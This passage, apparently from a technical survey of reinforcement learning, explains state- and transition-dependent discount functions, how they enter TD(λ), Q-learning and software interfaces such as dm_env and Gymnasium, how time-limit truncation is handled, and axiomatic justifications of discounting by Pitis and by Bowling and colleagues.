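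Emphatic weighting corrects both examples. In Yu's example, the weights become 10 and 0.5, so the first state counts 20 times as much as the second. In White's example, they become about 5.5 and 50, and the norm falls from 1.27 to 0.98.

Another option is to keep the ordinary weighting but solve $Aw = b$ directly from estimates of $A$ and $b$, as in the least-squares method used by Yu and colleagues. This requires only that $A$ be invertible. In White's example with the features 1 and 2 and all rewards equal to 0, the direct solution gives the correct weight of 0, while TD($\lambda$) moves away from it.

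## Learning algorithms and software interfaces

Most learning algorithms contain the constant $\gamma$ in only one or two places. White generalizes these algorithms by replacing the constant with $\gamma_{t+1}$, the discount on the transition the agent has just made. The learner receives this discount along with the reward, so the same loop works for episodic and continuing tasks.

### TD(λ) with a discount on each step

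TD(λ) updates its weights $w$ on every step from an error $\delta_t$ and an eligibility trace $e_t$:

$$\delta_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma_{t+1}\, x(s_{t+1})^\top w - x(s_t)^\top w$$
$$e_t = \gamma_t \lambda\, e_{t-1} + x(s_t)$$
$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\, \delta_t\, e_t$$

The trace uses the discount $\gamma_t$, which is one step behind the discount $\gamma_{t+1}$ in the error. The reward $R_{t+1}$ has a weight of 1 in the return from $s_t$ and a weight of $\gamma_t$ in the return from $s_{t-1}$, because only the transition from $s_{t-1}$ to $s_t$ comes before it. If $R_{t+1}$ is lower than expected, the estimate for $s_{t-1}$ should change by $\gamma_t$ times as much as the estimate for $s_t$, and $\lambda$ reduces this further. The discount $\gamma_{t+1}$ affects only what comes after $R_{t+1}$, so it multiplies the value of the next state.

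We can follow this on the three-state chain. Each state has its own estimate, which starts at 0. The step size is 0.1, $\lambda$ is 0.9, and the agent always goes right.

| Step | $\gamma_{t+1}$ | Error | Trace for $s_1, s_2, s_3$ | Values after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1 \to s_2$ | 1 | −1 | 1, 0, 0 | −0.1, 0, 0 |
| $s_2 \to s_3$ | 1 | −1 | 0.9, 1, 0 | −0.19, −0.1, 0 |
| $s_3 \to s_1$ | 0 | −1 | 0.81, 0.9, 1 | −0.271, −0.19, −0.1 |
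| $s_1 \to s_2$ | 1 | −0.919 | 1, 0, 0 | −0.363, −0.19, −0.1 |

On the third step the agent arrives in $s_1$, whose estimate is −0.19, but the zero discount keeps that estimate out of the error. The trace still holds all three states, so they all get credit for the last reward. On the fourth step the same zero discount multiplies the old trace and clears it, so only the estimate for $s_1$ changes. White calls the usual manual reset of the trace error-prone.

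If we also used $\gamma_{t+1}$ in the trace, the zero discount would apply one step too early. The values after three steps would be −0.19, −0.1 and −0.1, because $s_1$ and $s_2$ would get no credit for the last reward. The trace for $s_3$ would then carry over into the next attempt, and the fourth step would lower its value to about −0.18. The two versions are identical when the discount is constant, so a program with this mistake can pass every test on continuing tasks.

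Failing to clear the trace also makes the final estimates worse when the learner has to approximate values. If all three states share one estimate, it settles at about −2.07 when the trace clears at the goal and at −3 when it never clears. With a separate estimate for each state, both versions eventually reach the correct values.

### True online TD(λ) and emphatic learning

Van Seijen and Sutton introduced true online TD(λ), a refinement with extra correction terms, in 2014. Their pseudocode was for episodic tasks and treated one variable, $v_{\text{old}}$, specially at the start of each episode. White's version runs in a single loop. On each step it computes $v = w^\top x_t$ and $v' = w^\top x_{t+1}$ and then does the following:

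$$\delta = R_{t+1} + \gamma_{t+1}\, v' - v$$
$$e \leftarrow e + x_t$$
$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(\delta + v - v_{\text{old}})\, e - \alpha\,(v - v_{\text{old}})\, x_t$$
$$v_{\text{old}} \leftarrow v'$$
$$e \leftarrow \gamma_{t+1}\lambda \left[ e - \alpha\,(e^\top x_{t+1})\, x_{t+1} \right]$$

The last line applies the discount to the trace at the end of the step, so the program never has to store two discounts.

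The special treatment of $v_{\text{old}}$ is unnecessary. The first three steps on the chain give the same values as before. At the start of the fourth step, $v$ is −0.271 and $v_{\text{old}}$ is −0.19, left over from before the third update. The trace has just been multiplied by 0, so $e = x_t$ and the two terms with $v - v_{\text{old}}$ cancel, leaving the ordinary update $\alpha\,\delta\, x_t$.

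White's other pseudocode, for an emphatic least-squares method, has the discount in the wrong place. Emphatic learning carries a weight $F$ from each state to the next, and should scale it by the discount on the transition between them. The printed code instead multiplies the old $F$ by the discount on the transition out of the current state. On the chain with $\lambda = 0$, an interest of 1 everywhere and an agent that always goes right, $F$ should be 1, 2 and 3 for the three states. The printed code gives 2, 3 and 1, and a single value estimate shared by all three states would be −6 instead of −2. Multiplying $F$ by $\gamma_{t+1}$ at the end of the step, as the code already does for its trace, corrects this.

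### Q-learning and n-step returns

Q-learning estimates the optimal action values. Its target for the action just taken is

$$R_{t+1} + \gamma_{t+1} \max_{a'} q(s_{t+1}, a')$$

Many programs store past transitions in a replay buffer and learn from random samples of them. To use this target, they have to store the discount with each transition.

An $n$-step return adds up $n$ real rewards before it uses an estimate:

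$$\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \left( \prod_{j=1}^{k} \gamma_{t+j} \right) R_{t+k+1} + \left( \prod_{j=1}^{n} \gamma_{t+j} \right) \max_{a'} q(s_{t+n}, a')$$

The three-step return from $s_2$ in the chain covers three rewards of −1. The second transition reaches the goal, so the third reward and the final estimate have a weight of 0. The target is −2, which is correct even though the window runs one step into the next attempt. A program with a constant discount has to detect the goal and shorten the window.

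*Rainbow* (2017), a well-known deep learning paper, uses this notation. It combines several improvements to the deep Q-network (DQN), a version of Q-learning with a neural network, and defines the return using a product of per-step discounts. In its experiments, the discount is constant except at the end of an episode, where it is 0.

### Libraries that return a discount

These updates require $\gamma_{t+1}$, which DeepMind's *dm_env* (2019), a Python interface between environments and learning programs, returns on every step. Each call to `step` takes an action and returns a step type, a reward, a discount from 0 to 1 and an observation. The step type is FIRST, MID or LAST, depending on where the step falls in a sequence.

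The documentation stresses that the discount doesn't determine when a sequence ends. All four combinations are possible:

| | Discount above 0 | Discount of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **MID** | an ordinary step | the return stops but the run continues |
| **LAST** | the run stops but the return would have continued | an ordinary end of an episode |

White's chain belongs in the top row. The environment could return a discount of 0 at the goal, continue from $s_1$ and never return LAST. However, the documentation warns that an agent may treat the two kinds of ending differently. An agent with short-term memory may clear it on LAST but not on a MID step with a discount of 0, so it would carry memories from one attempt into the next.

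By default, the discount is 0 at a termination and 1 on every other step, including a truncation. A designer who wants a constant discount of 0.99 has to either return it from the environment or multiply by it in the learner, but not both. The discount can also be an array or a nested structure, so one environment could return a separate discount for each of several tasks. This suits the many learners of *Horde*. However, the library still puts rewards and discounts inside the environment, whereas White would keep them separate from it.

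TensorFlow's documentation for *tf_agents.trajectories.TimeStep* lists the same four fields as *dm_env*, including the discount. This class is part of TF-Agents, Google's library of learning algorithms. Environments in InstaDeep's Jumanji also return a discount. The latest release of *dm_env* is version 1.6, from December 2022. DeepMind discourages changes to the interface because much of its research code depends on it.

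### Gymnasium's two flags

Before version 0.26, OpenAI Gym's `step` method returned an observation, a reward, a flag called `done` and a dictionary of extra information. The flag meant only that the environment needed a reset. The dictionary recorded whether the agent had finished or run out of time, but many programmers never checked it. Gym 0.26 and all versions of Gymnasium, Gym's maintained successor, replace `done` with two flags, `terminated` and `truncated`.

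The Farama Foundation, the nonprofit that maintains Gymnasium, explained the change in a 2023 post. A terminal state has a value of 0, but a state where time runs out does not, so a learner that treats `done` the same way in both cases computes the wrong target in one of them. To see how common the mistake was, the foundation checked the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" on 21 July 2022. Only the TF-Agents tutorial handled the difference correctly. Four tutorials are a small sample, but beginners were likely to copy them. The foundation attributes this tutorial's success to TF-Agents returning a discount instead of `done`.

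It considered returning a discount in Gym too, and gives two reasons for deciding against it. One is that the change would be backwards compatible, which would make it hard to tell whether a tutorial had been updated. Replacing one flag with two changes the number of returned values, so old code stops with an error. This is a good argument for breaking old code, but a weaker one against using a discount. Old code would treat a discount of 1 as `done` and reset the environment after every ordinary step, which its author would soon notice. Returning the discount as a fifth value would also have caused an error.

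The foundation's other reason is that Gym describes only environments and is meant to be neutral about solution methods. For a constant discount that the programmer tunes, this makes sense. But Gymnasium already returns rewards, which belong to the task in White's terms, and `terminated` contains part of the discount function too. A learner with a constant $\gamma$ effectively uses

$$\gamma_{t+1} = \gamma\,(1 - \text{terminated})$$

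with the flag equal to 1 or 0. This covers ordinary episodes and continuing tasks. Soft termination, such as the 0.1 in the taxi experiment, needs a number that the flag can't carry, so the programmer has to pass it through the information dictionary and change the learner to read it.

*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) also describes termination as a signal that depends on the state reached. In its experimental functional interface, the reward function takes a state, an action and the next state, but the termination function takes only one state, so the chain would need an extra goal state. In the ordinary interface, however, the programmer writes the code inside `step` and can set the termination flag for a particular transition.

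The two-flag interface has since spread to other libraries. *Jaxnasium* (2026), a library for running environments on graphics processors, copies it, and notes that the similar library Gymnax has separated the flags since version 1.0. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes* list version 1.3.0, from April 2026, as the latest. *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment-Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still used that version in November.

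### What the single stream gets wrong at a time limit

A simulated robot that has learned to walk may never fall, so its episode may never end. Programs therefore usually stop a run after a set number of steps and move the agent to a start state, which also gives the learner more varied experience. Stopping a run this way is called truncation if the limit isn't part of the task.

White's single stream of experience handles this badly. Suppose an agent in the chain goes right from $s_2$ and reaches $s_3$ just as time runs out, and the program moves it to $s_1$. If the program records only where the agent ends up, the stream contains a step to the right from $s_2$ to $s_1$, which the environment's dynamics never produce. With the correct values of −3, −2 and −1, the possible targets for $s_2$ are:

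- **A discount of 0:** −1, as if the agent had reached the goal.
- **A discount of 1 and the start state's value:** −1 − 3 = −4, as if going right had sent the agent back.
- **A discount of 1 and the value of the state actually reached:** −1 − 1 = −2, which is correct.

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, call the last option partial-episode bootstrapping. Their target includes the next state's value, even at a timeout, unless the environment itself ends the episode. They list three differences from White's approach. One is that they use a constant discount, but their rule amounts to a discount of 0 at real endings and $\gamma$ elsewhere, which is a function in White's format. Another is that they consider their approach more suitable for tasks without a natural episodic structure. The most important is that their agent never experiences a transition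 from the last state of one run to the first state of the next.

Using the correct target can improve performance greatly. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot in runs of 200 steps, and with the correct target it learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In another task, where a ball pushes a cube to one location after another, they trained in runs of 50 steps and tested for 1,000. The corrected learner again did far better than the standard one.

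The correct target still depends on a good estimate for the state where the run stopped. Suppose every run in the chain starts in $s_1$ and stops after two steps. The agent reaches $s_3$ but never acts there, so $v(s_3)$ stays at its initial value of 0 and the estimate for $s_2$ becomes −1. A discount of 0 at the time limit would give the same wrong estimate. Using the start state's value would be worse, because $v(s_1) = -1 + v(s_2)$ and $v(s_2) = -1 + v(s_1)$ have no solution and both estimates would keep falling forever. Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the start states. If some runs start in $s_3$, its estimate reaches −1 and the other estimates become correct.

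Truncation doesn't always involve time. Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* also counts a robot leaving its permitted area as truncation. The same problem is likely to arise there, since every run stops at the boundary and the learner never sees what happens beyond it. If leaving the area is simply a failure, treating that as termination is safer.

#### When the limit belongs to the task

If a time limit is part of the task, as in the 50-step task discussed earlier, the state must include the time. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can stay in state A for a reward of 0 or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It can never leave B, where every step gives a reward of -1. If the task ends at a fixed time limit, the agent should wait in A and jump on the last step, for a return of 1. If the limit only interrupts an endless task with a discount of 0.99, jumping gives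 a return of $1 - 0.99 \cdot 100 = -98$, so the agent should never jump.

Towers and colleagues give the example of a car that must complete a fixed number of laps. If the finish line is a termination, the car may cross it so fast that it would crash just afterwards. If it is a truncation, the car should drive as if the race continued, which is slower but safer. The choice between the two flags in the software is therefore part of the task.

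#### Keeping the reset out of the learning data

We can represent a time limit in a single stream by recording two events instead of one. The agent first goes from $s_2$ to $s_3$ as usual, with a discount of 1, and the program then moves it from $s_3$ to $s_1$. The learner should skip the second event and clear its trace. *dm_env* works this way. At a time limit, it returns the state reached, marked LAST, with a positive discount. The next call ignores the action and returns a start state marked FIRST, with no reward or discount.

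The discount has to be positive so that the error includes the value of $s_3$, but a positive discount would also carry the trace into the next run, so clearing the trace needs a separate signal. *rl-triton* (2026), a library of fast routines for this kind of calculation, therefore cuts the carried-over credit at both terminations and truncations, but sets the next value to 0 only at terminations.

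White's format could also handle this with an extra "reset" action that the program takes at the time limit and that no policy in $\mathcal{P}$ ever takes. An off-policy learner gives this action a weight of 0, so it would make no update for the reset and would clear its trace. The drawback is that even a learner following its own policy would need off-policy corrections.

### Mistakes in replay buffers and automatic resets

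To save time, programs often run many copies of an environment at once and reset each copy automatically when its run ends. The automatic reset makes it easy to record the wrong next state. If the run has really ended, the mistake has no effect, because the next state's value is multiplied by a discount of 0. If a time limit cut the run off, the discount isn't 0, so the mistake changes the target. The table uses the same cut-off run as before, with correct values of −3, −2 and −1.

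| Mistake | Target | Correct target |
|---|---|---|
| Treating `truncated` as `terminated` | $s_2$: −1 | −2 |
| Storing the next run's first state as the next state | $s_2$: −1 − 3 = −4 | −2 |
| Storing a target calculated when all estimates were 0 | $s_2$: −1 + 0 = −1 | −2 |
| Learning from the reset as a step with a reward of 0 | $s_3$: 0 − 3 = −3 | −1 |

If a learner treats timeouts as endings, its estimate for $s_2$ becomes an average of correct and incorrect targets. With 10% of the steps from $s_2$ cut off, the average is $0.9 \cdot (-2) + 0.1 \cdot (-1) = -1.9$. The share of steps cut off changes as the agent improves, but a large replay buffer still holds transitions from earlier policies, so the estimate partly reflects an outdated share. Pardo and colleagues repeated a gridworld experiment in which larger buffers had severely slowed learning. Once they used the correct target at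 timeouts, the agent learned much faster and buffer size had almost no effect.

**Precomputed targets.** *Bridging the Gap* (2026) trains walking robots in a simulator that returns the state after the reset. Learners that discard their data after each update can add the estimated value of the last state to the reward, since they use the result almost immediately. In a replay buffer, the stored estimate goes out of date as the value estimates and the policy change. The paper therefore changes the simulator's interface to provide the state before the reset and stores it in the buffer, so the learner can recalculate the target at each update. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026), which returns agents to the start at random times, also calculates its replay targets from the transition without the reset.

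Older versions of Gymnasium reset each copy of the environment on the same step that ended its episode. They returned an observation from the new episode and put the final observation of the old one in the information dictionary, where a programmer could easily miss it. The release notes for version 1.0.0 give the dictionary key as `final_observation`, but the sample code just below uses `next_obs`. *The Value of Autoresetting*, a blog post by the Gymnasium developer pseudo-rnd-thoughts, gives it as `final_obs`.

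**The extra reset step.** Version 1.0.0 switched to resetting on the next step. The program now gets the final observation in the usual place, but the following call returns the start of the new run, which looks like one more transition. According to the release notes, programmers should leave this step out of the replay buffer, or mask its error if they learn directly from the stream. Users who relied on the old behaviour asked for it back, so since version 1.1 the built-in environments support resetting on the same step, on the next step or not at all. Resetting on the next step remains the default for environments created with the standard function, according to Farama Foundation's *Deep Dive*. Code written for one mode can run in another without raising an error and learn from the wrong transitions, so a program should check the mode before training.

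## Use in textbooks, preference theory and later research

White's discount depends on the state, the action and the next state, and it lies between 0 and 1. Later work has changed both the inputs and the range:

| Work | The discount depends on | Range | Source of the discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutton and Barto | state entered | 0 to 1 | task designer |
| Pitis | state and action | any positive number | preferences |
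| Bowling and colleagues | observation and action | 0 to 1 | preferences |
| Chen and Allen | state, action, next state and time | 0 upward | task designer |
| *AdaGamma* | state left | 0.9 to 0.999 | the learner itself |

### The termination function in the standard textbook

Sutton and Barto introduce a varying discount near the end of their chapter on eligibility traces. They call it the termination function, and the return becomes

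$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma(S_{t+1})\, G_{t+1}$$

The same passage lets $\lambda$ depend on both the state and the action, but the discount depends only on the state.

This return lets them describe episodes within a single stream of experience. A former terminal state gets a discount of 0, and the next step leads from it to a start state. With a constant discount in all other states, this gives the usual episodic task. Suppose we add a goal state after $s_3$ in White's chain, with a reward of 0 for the step back to $s_1$. If the agent always goes right, the goal state has a value of −3, because its value includes the rewards of the next attempt. The book's episodic algorithms set the value of a terminal state to 0 instead. This difference doesn't change the values of the other states, because a discount of 0 multiplies the goal's value wherever it enters them.

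Sutton and Barto require the product of the discounts along a run to approach 0 with probability 1, to keep the sums finite. When rewards are bounded, this is enough for finitely many states but not for infinitely many. Suppose an agent walks down an endless corridor, and the discount on entering cell $k$ is $k/(k+1)$. After $n$ steps the product is $1/(n+1)$, which approaches 0, but with a reward of 1 per step the return is $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \cdots$, which is infinite.

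The book also uses the term "pseudo termination", as *Horde* does, and treats a constant discount as an example of it. Episodic tasks and discounted continuing tasks then differ only in their termination functions. Sutton and Barto write that the undiscounted continuing case "still needs some special treatment". With a discount of 1 in every state, the product of the discounts never shrinks, so the book uses average reward for these tasks.

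The last chapter uses the termination function again, as part of the definitions of a general value function and an option. An option there consists of a policy and a termination function, and an ordinary action is an option whose termination function is 0 everywhere. Learning many general value functions can help with the main task. For example, a neural network can have one output for the main value function and others for easier predictions over shorter horizons, with all the outputs sharing the earlier layers. Features learned for the easier predictions may then be useful for the main one. According to the book, extra tasks such as predicting changes in pixels have greatly sped up learning in many cases.

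The rest of the book makes little use of the idea. The chapter after the one on traces returns to separate algorithms for episodic and continuing tasks. The bibliography lists several papers that White co-wrote but not her 2017 paper, and the historical notes trace the varying discount to options and to Maei and Sutton's 2010 algorithm. The textbook is therefore evidence that the older, state-based form has caught on, but little evidence of whether White's has.

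### Deriving the discount from preferences

A designer can choose any discount function, but that doesn't explain why a rational agent should have one. Pitis starts from the agent's preferences and asks which discounts are compatible with them. In the paper's main example, an agent walks along a cliff forever on a low, middle or high path. It can jump down one path at a time but can't climb back up. Staying forever on the low path is worth 100, on the middle path 0, and on the high path 50. Routes that change paths also have assigned values. With a constant discount of 0.9, the rewards that fit the best routes make the high path worth −30 and the middle path −20, so the middle path wrongly ranks above the high path.

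For example, suppose the best plan for an agent on the middle path is worth 80, and taking one more step along the path before following that plan is worth 70. On the high path, suppose these values are 70 and 60.

| | Middle path | High path |
|---|---|---|
| Best plan | 80 | 70 |
| One step along the path, then the best plan | 70 | 60 |
| Reward per step at a discount of 0.9 | 70 − 0.9 · 80 = −2 | 60 − 0.9 · 70 = −3 |
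| Implied value of staying forever | −2/0.1 = −20 | −3/0.1 = −30 |
| Assigned value of staying forever | 0 | 50 |

Another constant discount doesn't help. For any $\gamma$ below 1, the implied value of the middle path minus that of the high path is

$$\frac{(70 - 80\gamma) - (60 - 70\gamma)}{1-\gamma} = 10$$

If each path has its own discount, all the values fit. The middle path needs a reward of 0 and a discount of 0.875, and the high path needs a reward of 25 and a discount of 0.5. Staying on the high path is then worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50, and taking it for one step before following the best plan is worth 25 + 0.5 · 70 = 60.

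#### The seven axioms

Pitis applies preferences to "prospects", which are pairs of a starting state and a policy to follow from there. Preferences over completed runs would leave out risks the agent took that didn't materialize. A preference between two prospects must not depend on the time or on what happened before, but we can always meet this condition by adding enough history to the state.

The first four axioms are the standard ones for choices between lotteries: asymmetry, negative transitivity, independence and continuity. If they hold, we can give every prospect a number, its utility, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The other three are specific to decisions over time:

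- If two policies lead to exactly the same behaviour from a state, the agent is indifferent between them there.
- If the agent prefers one plan to another before taking an action, it still prefers that plan just after taking the action, before it knows the next state. The reverse also holds. This is dynamic consistency.
- If the agent follows one policy for $n$ steps and then switches to another, the utility approaches that of never switching as $n$ grows.

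The discount comes from dynamic consistency. Take a state $s$, an action $a$ and any plan $\Pi$ for the steps after it. The plan has one utility before the action and another just after it. These two scales rank all plans, and all lotteries over plans, in the same order. Two utility scales with this property can differ only in their zero point and their unit, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. Therefore

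$$U(s, a\Pi) = R(s, a) + \Gamma(s, a)\, \mathbb{E}\left[U(s', \Pi)\right]$$

The shift in the zero point is the reward, and the ratio of the units is the discount. The argument does not require this ratio to be below 1.

Earlier work by Meyer and by Epstein reached a similar formula with discounts of at most 1. They assigned a utility to every sequence of states and actions, including sequences that repeat one step many times, and assumed that these utilities are bounded. With a discount above 1, the utilities would grow without limit as the step repeated. Pitis replies that some of these sequences can never happen. A chess program doesn't need a preference about playing the same pawn move on every turn. The last axiom still requires discounting in the long run.

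#### Two parts of White's definition that the axioms exclude

Pitis describes the result as justifying a slight generalization of White's formalism. Unlike White's, this version allows discounts above 1, but it excludes two things that White allows.

The first is a discount that depends on the next state. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to state A, with a discount of 0.1, or state B, with a discount of 1. Plan 1 is worth 10 in A and 0 in B, while plan 2 is worth 0 in A and 4 in B. Just after the action, before the agent knows which state it will reach, plan 1 is worth 5 on average and plan 2 is worth 2. Before the action, the discounts reduce plan 1 to 0.5 · 0.1 · 10 = 0.5 and leave plan 2 at 0.5 · 1 · 4 = 2. The agent would plan to follow plan 2 and then switch to plan 1, which violates dynamic consistency. Hypothetical states like White's would remove the conflict if the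 discount applied when the agent left them instead of when it entered them.

The axioms also exclude a discount of 0 whenever the agent still has choices that matter afterwards. In the chain, an agent about to finish from $s_3$ has no reason to care how it behaves in the next attempt, but once it reaches $s_1$ it prefers going right. Pitis avoids this conflict by representing the end of an episode with an absorbing state, where the agent has no choices left. The axioms therefore support soft termination but not White's way of writing episodes as a single stream.

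#### When a constant discount is good enough

A constant discount can still produce the right behaviour. For any $\gamma$ below 1, Pitis proves that exactly one reward function gives every state and action its correct utility under the best policy:

$$R(s, a) = U^*(s, a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[U^*(s')\right]$$

The rewards of −2 and −3 in the cliff example come from this formula. An agent that finds the best policy behaves the same way with either kind of discount, which weakens the case for varying discounts. But we need to know the best utilities to compute these rewards, and worse policies can still get the wrong values.

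For an agent that stays on one path, the error is

$$u - v = \frac{\gamma - \Gamma}{1 - \Gamma}\,(v^* - v)$$

where $u$ is the true utility, $v$ is the value under the constant discount, and $v^*$ is the value of the best plan. On the middle path this gives $(0.025/0.125) \cdot 100 = 20$, which raises −20 to the correct 0. On the high path it gives $(0.4/0.5) \cdot 100 = 80$, which raises −30 to 50. The error disappears for the best policy. A real agent rarely finds that policy, so it may choose between two poor ones and pick the worse.

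Setting $\Gamma$ by hand would be difficult because small changes have large effects. Raising a constant discount from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a steady reward of 1 per step from 100 to about 111. Pitis suggests it may be easier to ask people about long-run effects than about the discount on one step, but acknowledges there is no obvious way to ask about prospects.

### The reward hypothesis

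Bowling and colleagues examine Sutton's "reward hypothesis", the claim that we can think of any goal as maximizing the expected sum of a reward signal. The claim is ambiguous until we specify the kind of sum, and they use White's discounted sum so that one definition covers episodic, discounted and average-reward goals.

They define preferences over finite histories of observations and actions. To state their new axiom, let $t$ be one step, consisting of an observation and an action, and let $t \cdot A$ be the history $A$ with this step added at the front. The axiom, temporal γ-indifference, is that for every step $t$ and any two histories (or lotteries over histories) $A$ and $B$, the agent is indifferent between two lotteries:

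$$p\,(t\cdot A) + (1-p)\,B \;\sim\; p\,(t\cdot B) + (1-p)\,A$$

Here $p = 1/(1+\gamma(t))$ is a probability. If $\gamma(t) = 1$, each lottery is a fair coin flip, and the agent is indifferent to which of the two histories the extra step delays. If $\gamma(t) = 0$, the axiom reduces to $t \cdot A \sim t \cdot B$, so nothing after that step matters.

For a case in between, suppose $\gamma(t) = 0.5$, the step itself is worth 1, $A$ is worth 10 and $B$ is worth 4. Then $t \cdot A$ is worth 1 + 0.5 · 10 = 6 and $t \cdot B$ is worth 1 + 0.5 · 4 = 3. The two lotteries have the same expected utility:

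$$\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 6 + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 4 = \tfrac{16}{3} \qquad\qquad \tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 3 + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 10 = \tfrac{16}{3}$$

Adding the step at the front halves the difference between $A$ and $B$, from 6 to 3.

The formula for the return follows in a few lines. The standard lottery axioms give every history a utility $u$, and we can set the utility of the empty history to 0. Let $B$ be the empty history and call the utility of a single step its reward, $r(t) = u(t)$. Taking expected utilities on both sides of the axiom and multiplying by $1 + \gamma(t)$ gives

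$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\, u(h)$$

for any history $h$. This is the backward rule with a discount on each step. Bowling and colleagues also prove the converse, that any reward and discount of this form satisfy the axioms. They have published a version of the theorem in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs.

They also give an algorithm that recovers the rewards and discounts from preferences. It compares taking a step once with taking it twice, and computes $\gamma(t) = u(t \cdot t)/u(t) - 1$. If a step is worth 2 and has a discount of 0.5, taking it twice is worth 3, so the formula gives 3/2 − 1 = 0.5. The formula fails for any step with a reward of 0, where it becomes 0/0. Many tasks give a reward only at the goal, so this would affect most of their steps. We could instead put the step before some history $h$ with a nonzero utility and use $(u(t \cdot h) - u(t))/u(h)$.

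#### Zero discounts and the next state

The new axiom allows a discount of 0, which dynamic consistency rules out. Bowling and colleagues state that, if the discount can be any non-negative number, the new axiom is equivalent to one from Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, under which the agent prefers $A$ to $B$ exactly when it prefers $t \cdot A$ to $t \cdot B$. But the proof assumes a positive discount. The equivalence fails at 0, because the agent is then indifferent between $t \cdot A$ and $t \cdot B$ even if it prefers $A$ to $B$.

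In the basic version, the discount depends only on the current observation and action. But the theorem holds for histories built from any countable set of steps, and a second version uses the designer's observations instead of the agent's. If the designer observes the state, the action and the next state as a single step, the discount becomes White's $\gamma(s, a, s')$, which can be 0. This approach therefore supports White's definition more fully than Pitis's axioms do.

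In the second version, the agent receives rewards that the designer has already multiplied by all earlier discounts. After a discount of 0, every reward would be 0, so an agent in the chain would get no useful signal from its second attempt onwards. Bowling and colleagues mention passing the reward and the discount separately instead, as *dm_env* does. This is the better choice for tasks that restart.

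#### Average reward from finite sums

Bowling and colleagues compare two policies by their expected discounted sums of rewards over the first $n$ steps. One policy is at least as good as another if its sum is at least as large for every $n$ from some point on. The sums don't need a finite limit, so the comparison also works when every discount is 1.

Suppose policy A earns 1 on every step, while policy B earns 50 on the first step and 0.5 on each step after that. Both totals are infinite, but after $n$ steps A has $n$ and B has $50 + 0.5(n-1)$, so A is ahead from step 100 on. The total of the policy with the higher average reward always moves ahead eventually and stays ahead. If the averages are equal, the preferred policy is the one whose total takes a lasting lead.

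Some pairs of policies can't be ranked by total reward. If one policy earns 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on, and the other earns 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on, their running totals are 1, 1, 3, 3 and 0, 2, 2, 4 over the first four steps, and the lead keeps changing on every step. The lottery axioms require that the agent can compare any two finite histories, but this doesn't guarantee that it can compare any two policies.

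The rule ranks policies without giving states finite values. A learner that bootstraps needs finite values, so it would still have to subtract the average reward. The textbook's remark about special treatment therefore still applies to the algorithms.

The comparison also has a weakness when episodes form a single stream, because one discount of 0 removes all later rewards from the sum. In the chain, a policy that goes right three times and then left forever scores −3, the same as one that always goes right. This is less of a problem for White's definition, because a new return starts in every state and her control objective weights the values of all states. Bowling and colleagues could rule out this example by restricting the comparison to policies that depend only on the current state.

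#### Goals that violate the axioms

Both derivations are conditional: a goal must satisfy the axioms before the formula follows. One common kind of goal that doesn't is maximizing reward subject to a limit on average cost. Under the independence axiom, mixing two options with the same third option can't change which of them is better. Suppose the average cost may not exceed 1, and the agent has these options:

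| Option | Reward | Average cost | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 1 | yes |
| Y | 10 | 2 | no |
| Half X, half nothing | 2.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| Half Y, half nothing | 5 | 1 | yes |

X is better than Y, but half of Y is better than half of X. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that goals with hard limits on averages can violate both independence and continuity. The theorems don't settle whether such limits are irrational or the axioms are too narrow for some reasonable goals. For an engineer who has to meet a legal limit on average emissions, rejecting an axiom seems more sensible than rejecting the limit.

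People also violate the lottery axioms in experiments. Bowling and colleagues reply that how people behave is different from how they could rationally state their goals. This defends the axioms as a standard for stating goals, but a designer inferring someone's discounts from their choices would still have to handle inconsistent choices.

### Using transition discounts to shape behaviour

Chen and Allen credit White for transition-based discounts and use the full function $\gamma(s, a, s')$, which they also let vary with time. Their motivation comes partly from finance, where bond pricing uses a different interest rate for each maturity. Japan had negative interest rates for eight years from 2016, which would correspond to discounts above 1.

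Transition-based discounts can change which policy is optimal without changing the states, actions or rewards. Suppose two routes to a goal both take four steps, and the only reward is 10 on the last step. If every transition on the first route has a discount of 0.99 and every transition on the second has 0.9, the returns are $0.99^3 \cdot 10 \approx 9.7$ and $0.9^3 \cdot 10 \approx 7.3$, so the agent takes the first route. If each step instead has a reward of −1 and the task ends at the goal, the returns are about −3.94 and −3.44, so the agent takes the second. A designer who wants to steer the agent with discounts therefore has to know the sign of the rewards along each route. The effect of changing the rewards directly would usually be easier to predict.

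Chen and Allen also adapt reward shaping, a method that adds rewards to guide learning but leaves the best policy unchanged. With a discount on each transition, the added reward is

$$\gamma(s, a, s')\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\Phi$ is any function of the state, such as a guess at its value. Over a whole run the terms cancel except for $-\Phi$ of the first state, which no policy can affect. In the chain, let $\Phi$ be −3, −2 and −1 for the three states. The step from $s_1$ to $s_2$ then has a total reward of −1 − 2 + 3 = 0, and the step to the goal has −1 + 0 · (−3) + 1 = 0. A program that used a discount of 1 for the shaping term at the goal would get −1 − 3 + 1 = −3 there, because it would include the start state of the next attempt.

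In Chen and Allen's experiments, an agent moves through a gridworld whose dynamics change over time. Ordinary Q-learning failed to learn the best route, while their version succeeded under several choices of rewards and discounts. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the discounts, since their method also learns separate values for each time step, which the changing dynamics require. Better evidence that the discounts matter is that the agent learned different routes under different settings. Chen and Allen also extend results, including the policy gradient theorem, for methods that adjust a policy directly.

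Parts of the idea also appear in the machine-failure predictions and the survival-based discount described earlier. Pitis lists a 2017 paper by Silver and colleagues that uses transition-dependent discounts.

### Discounts that the learner tunes

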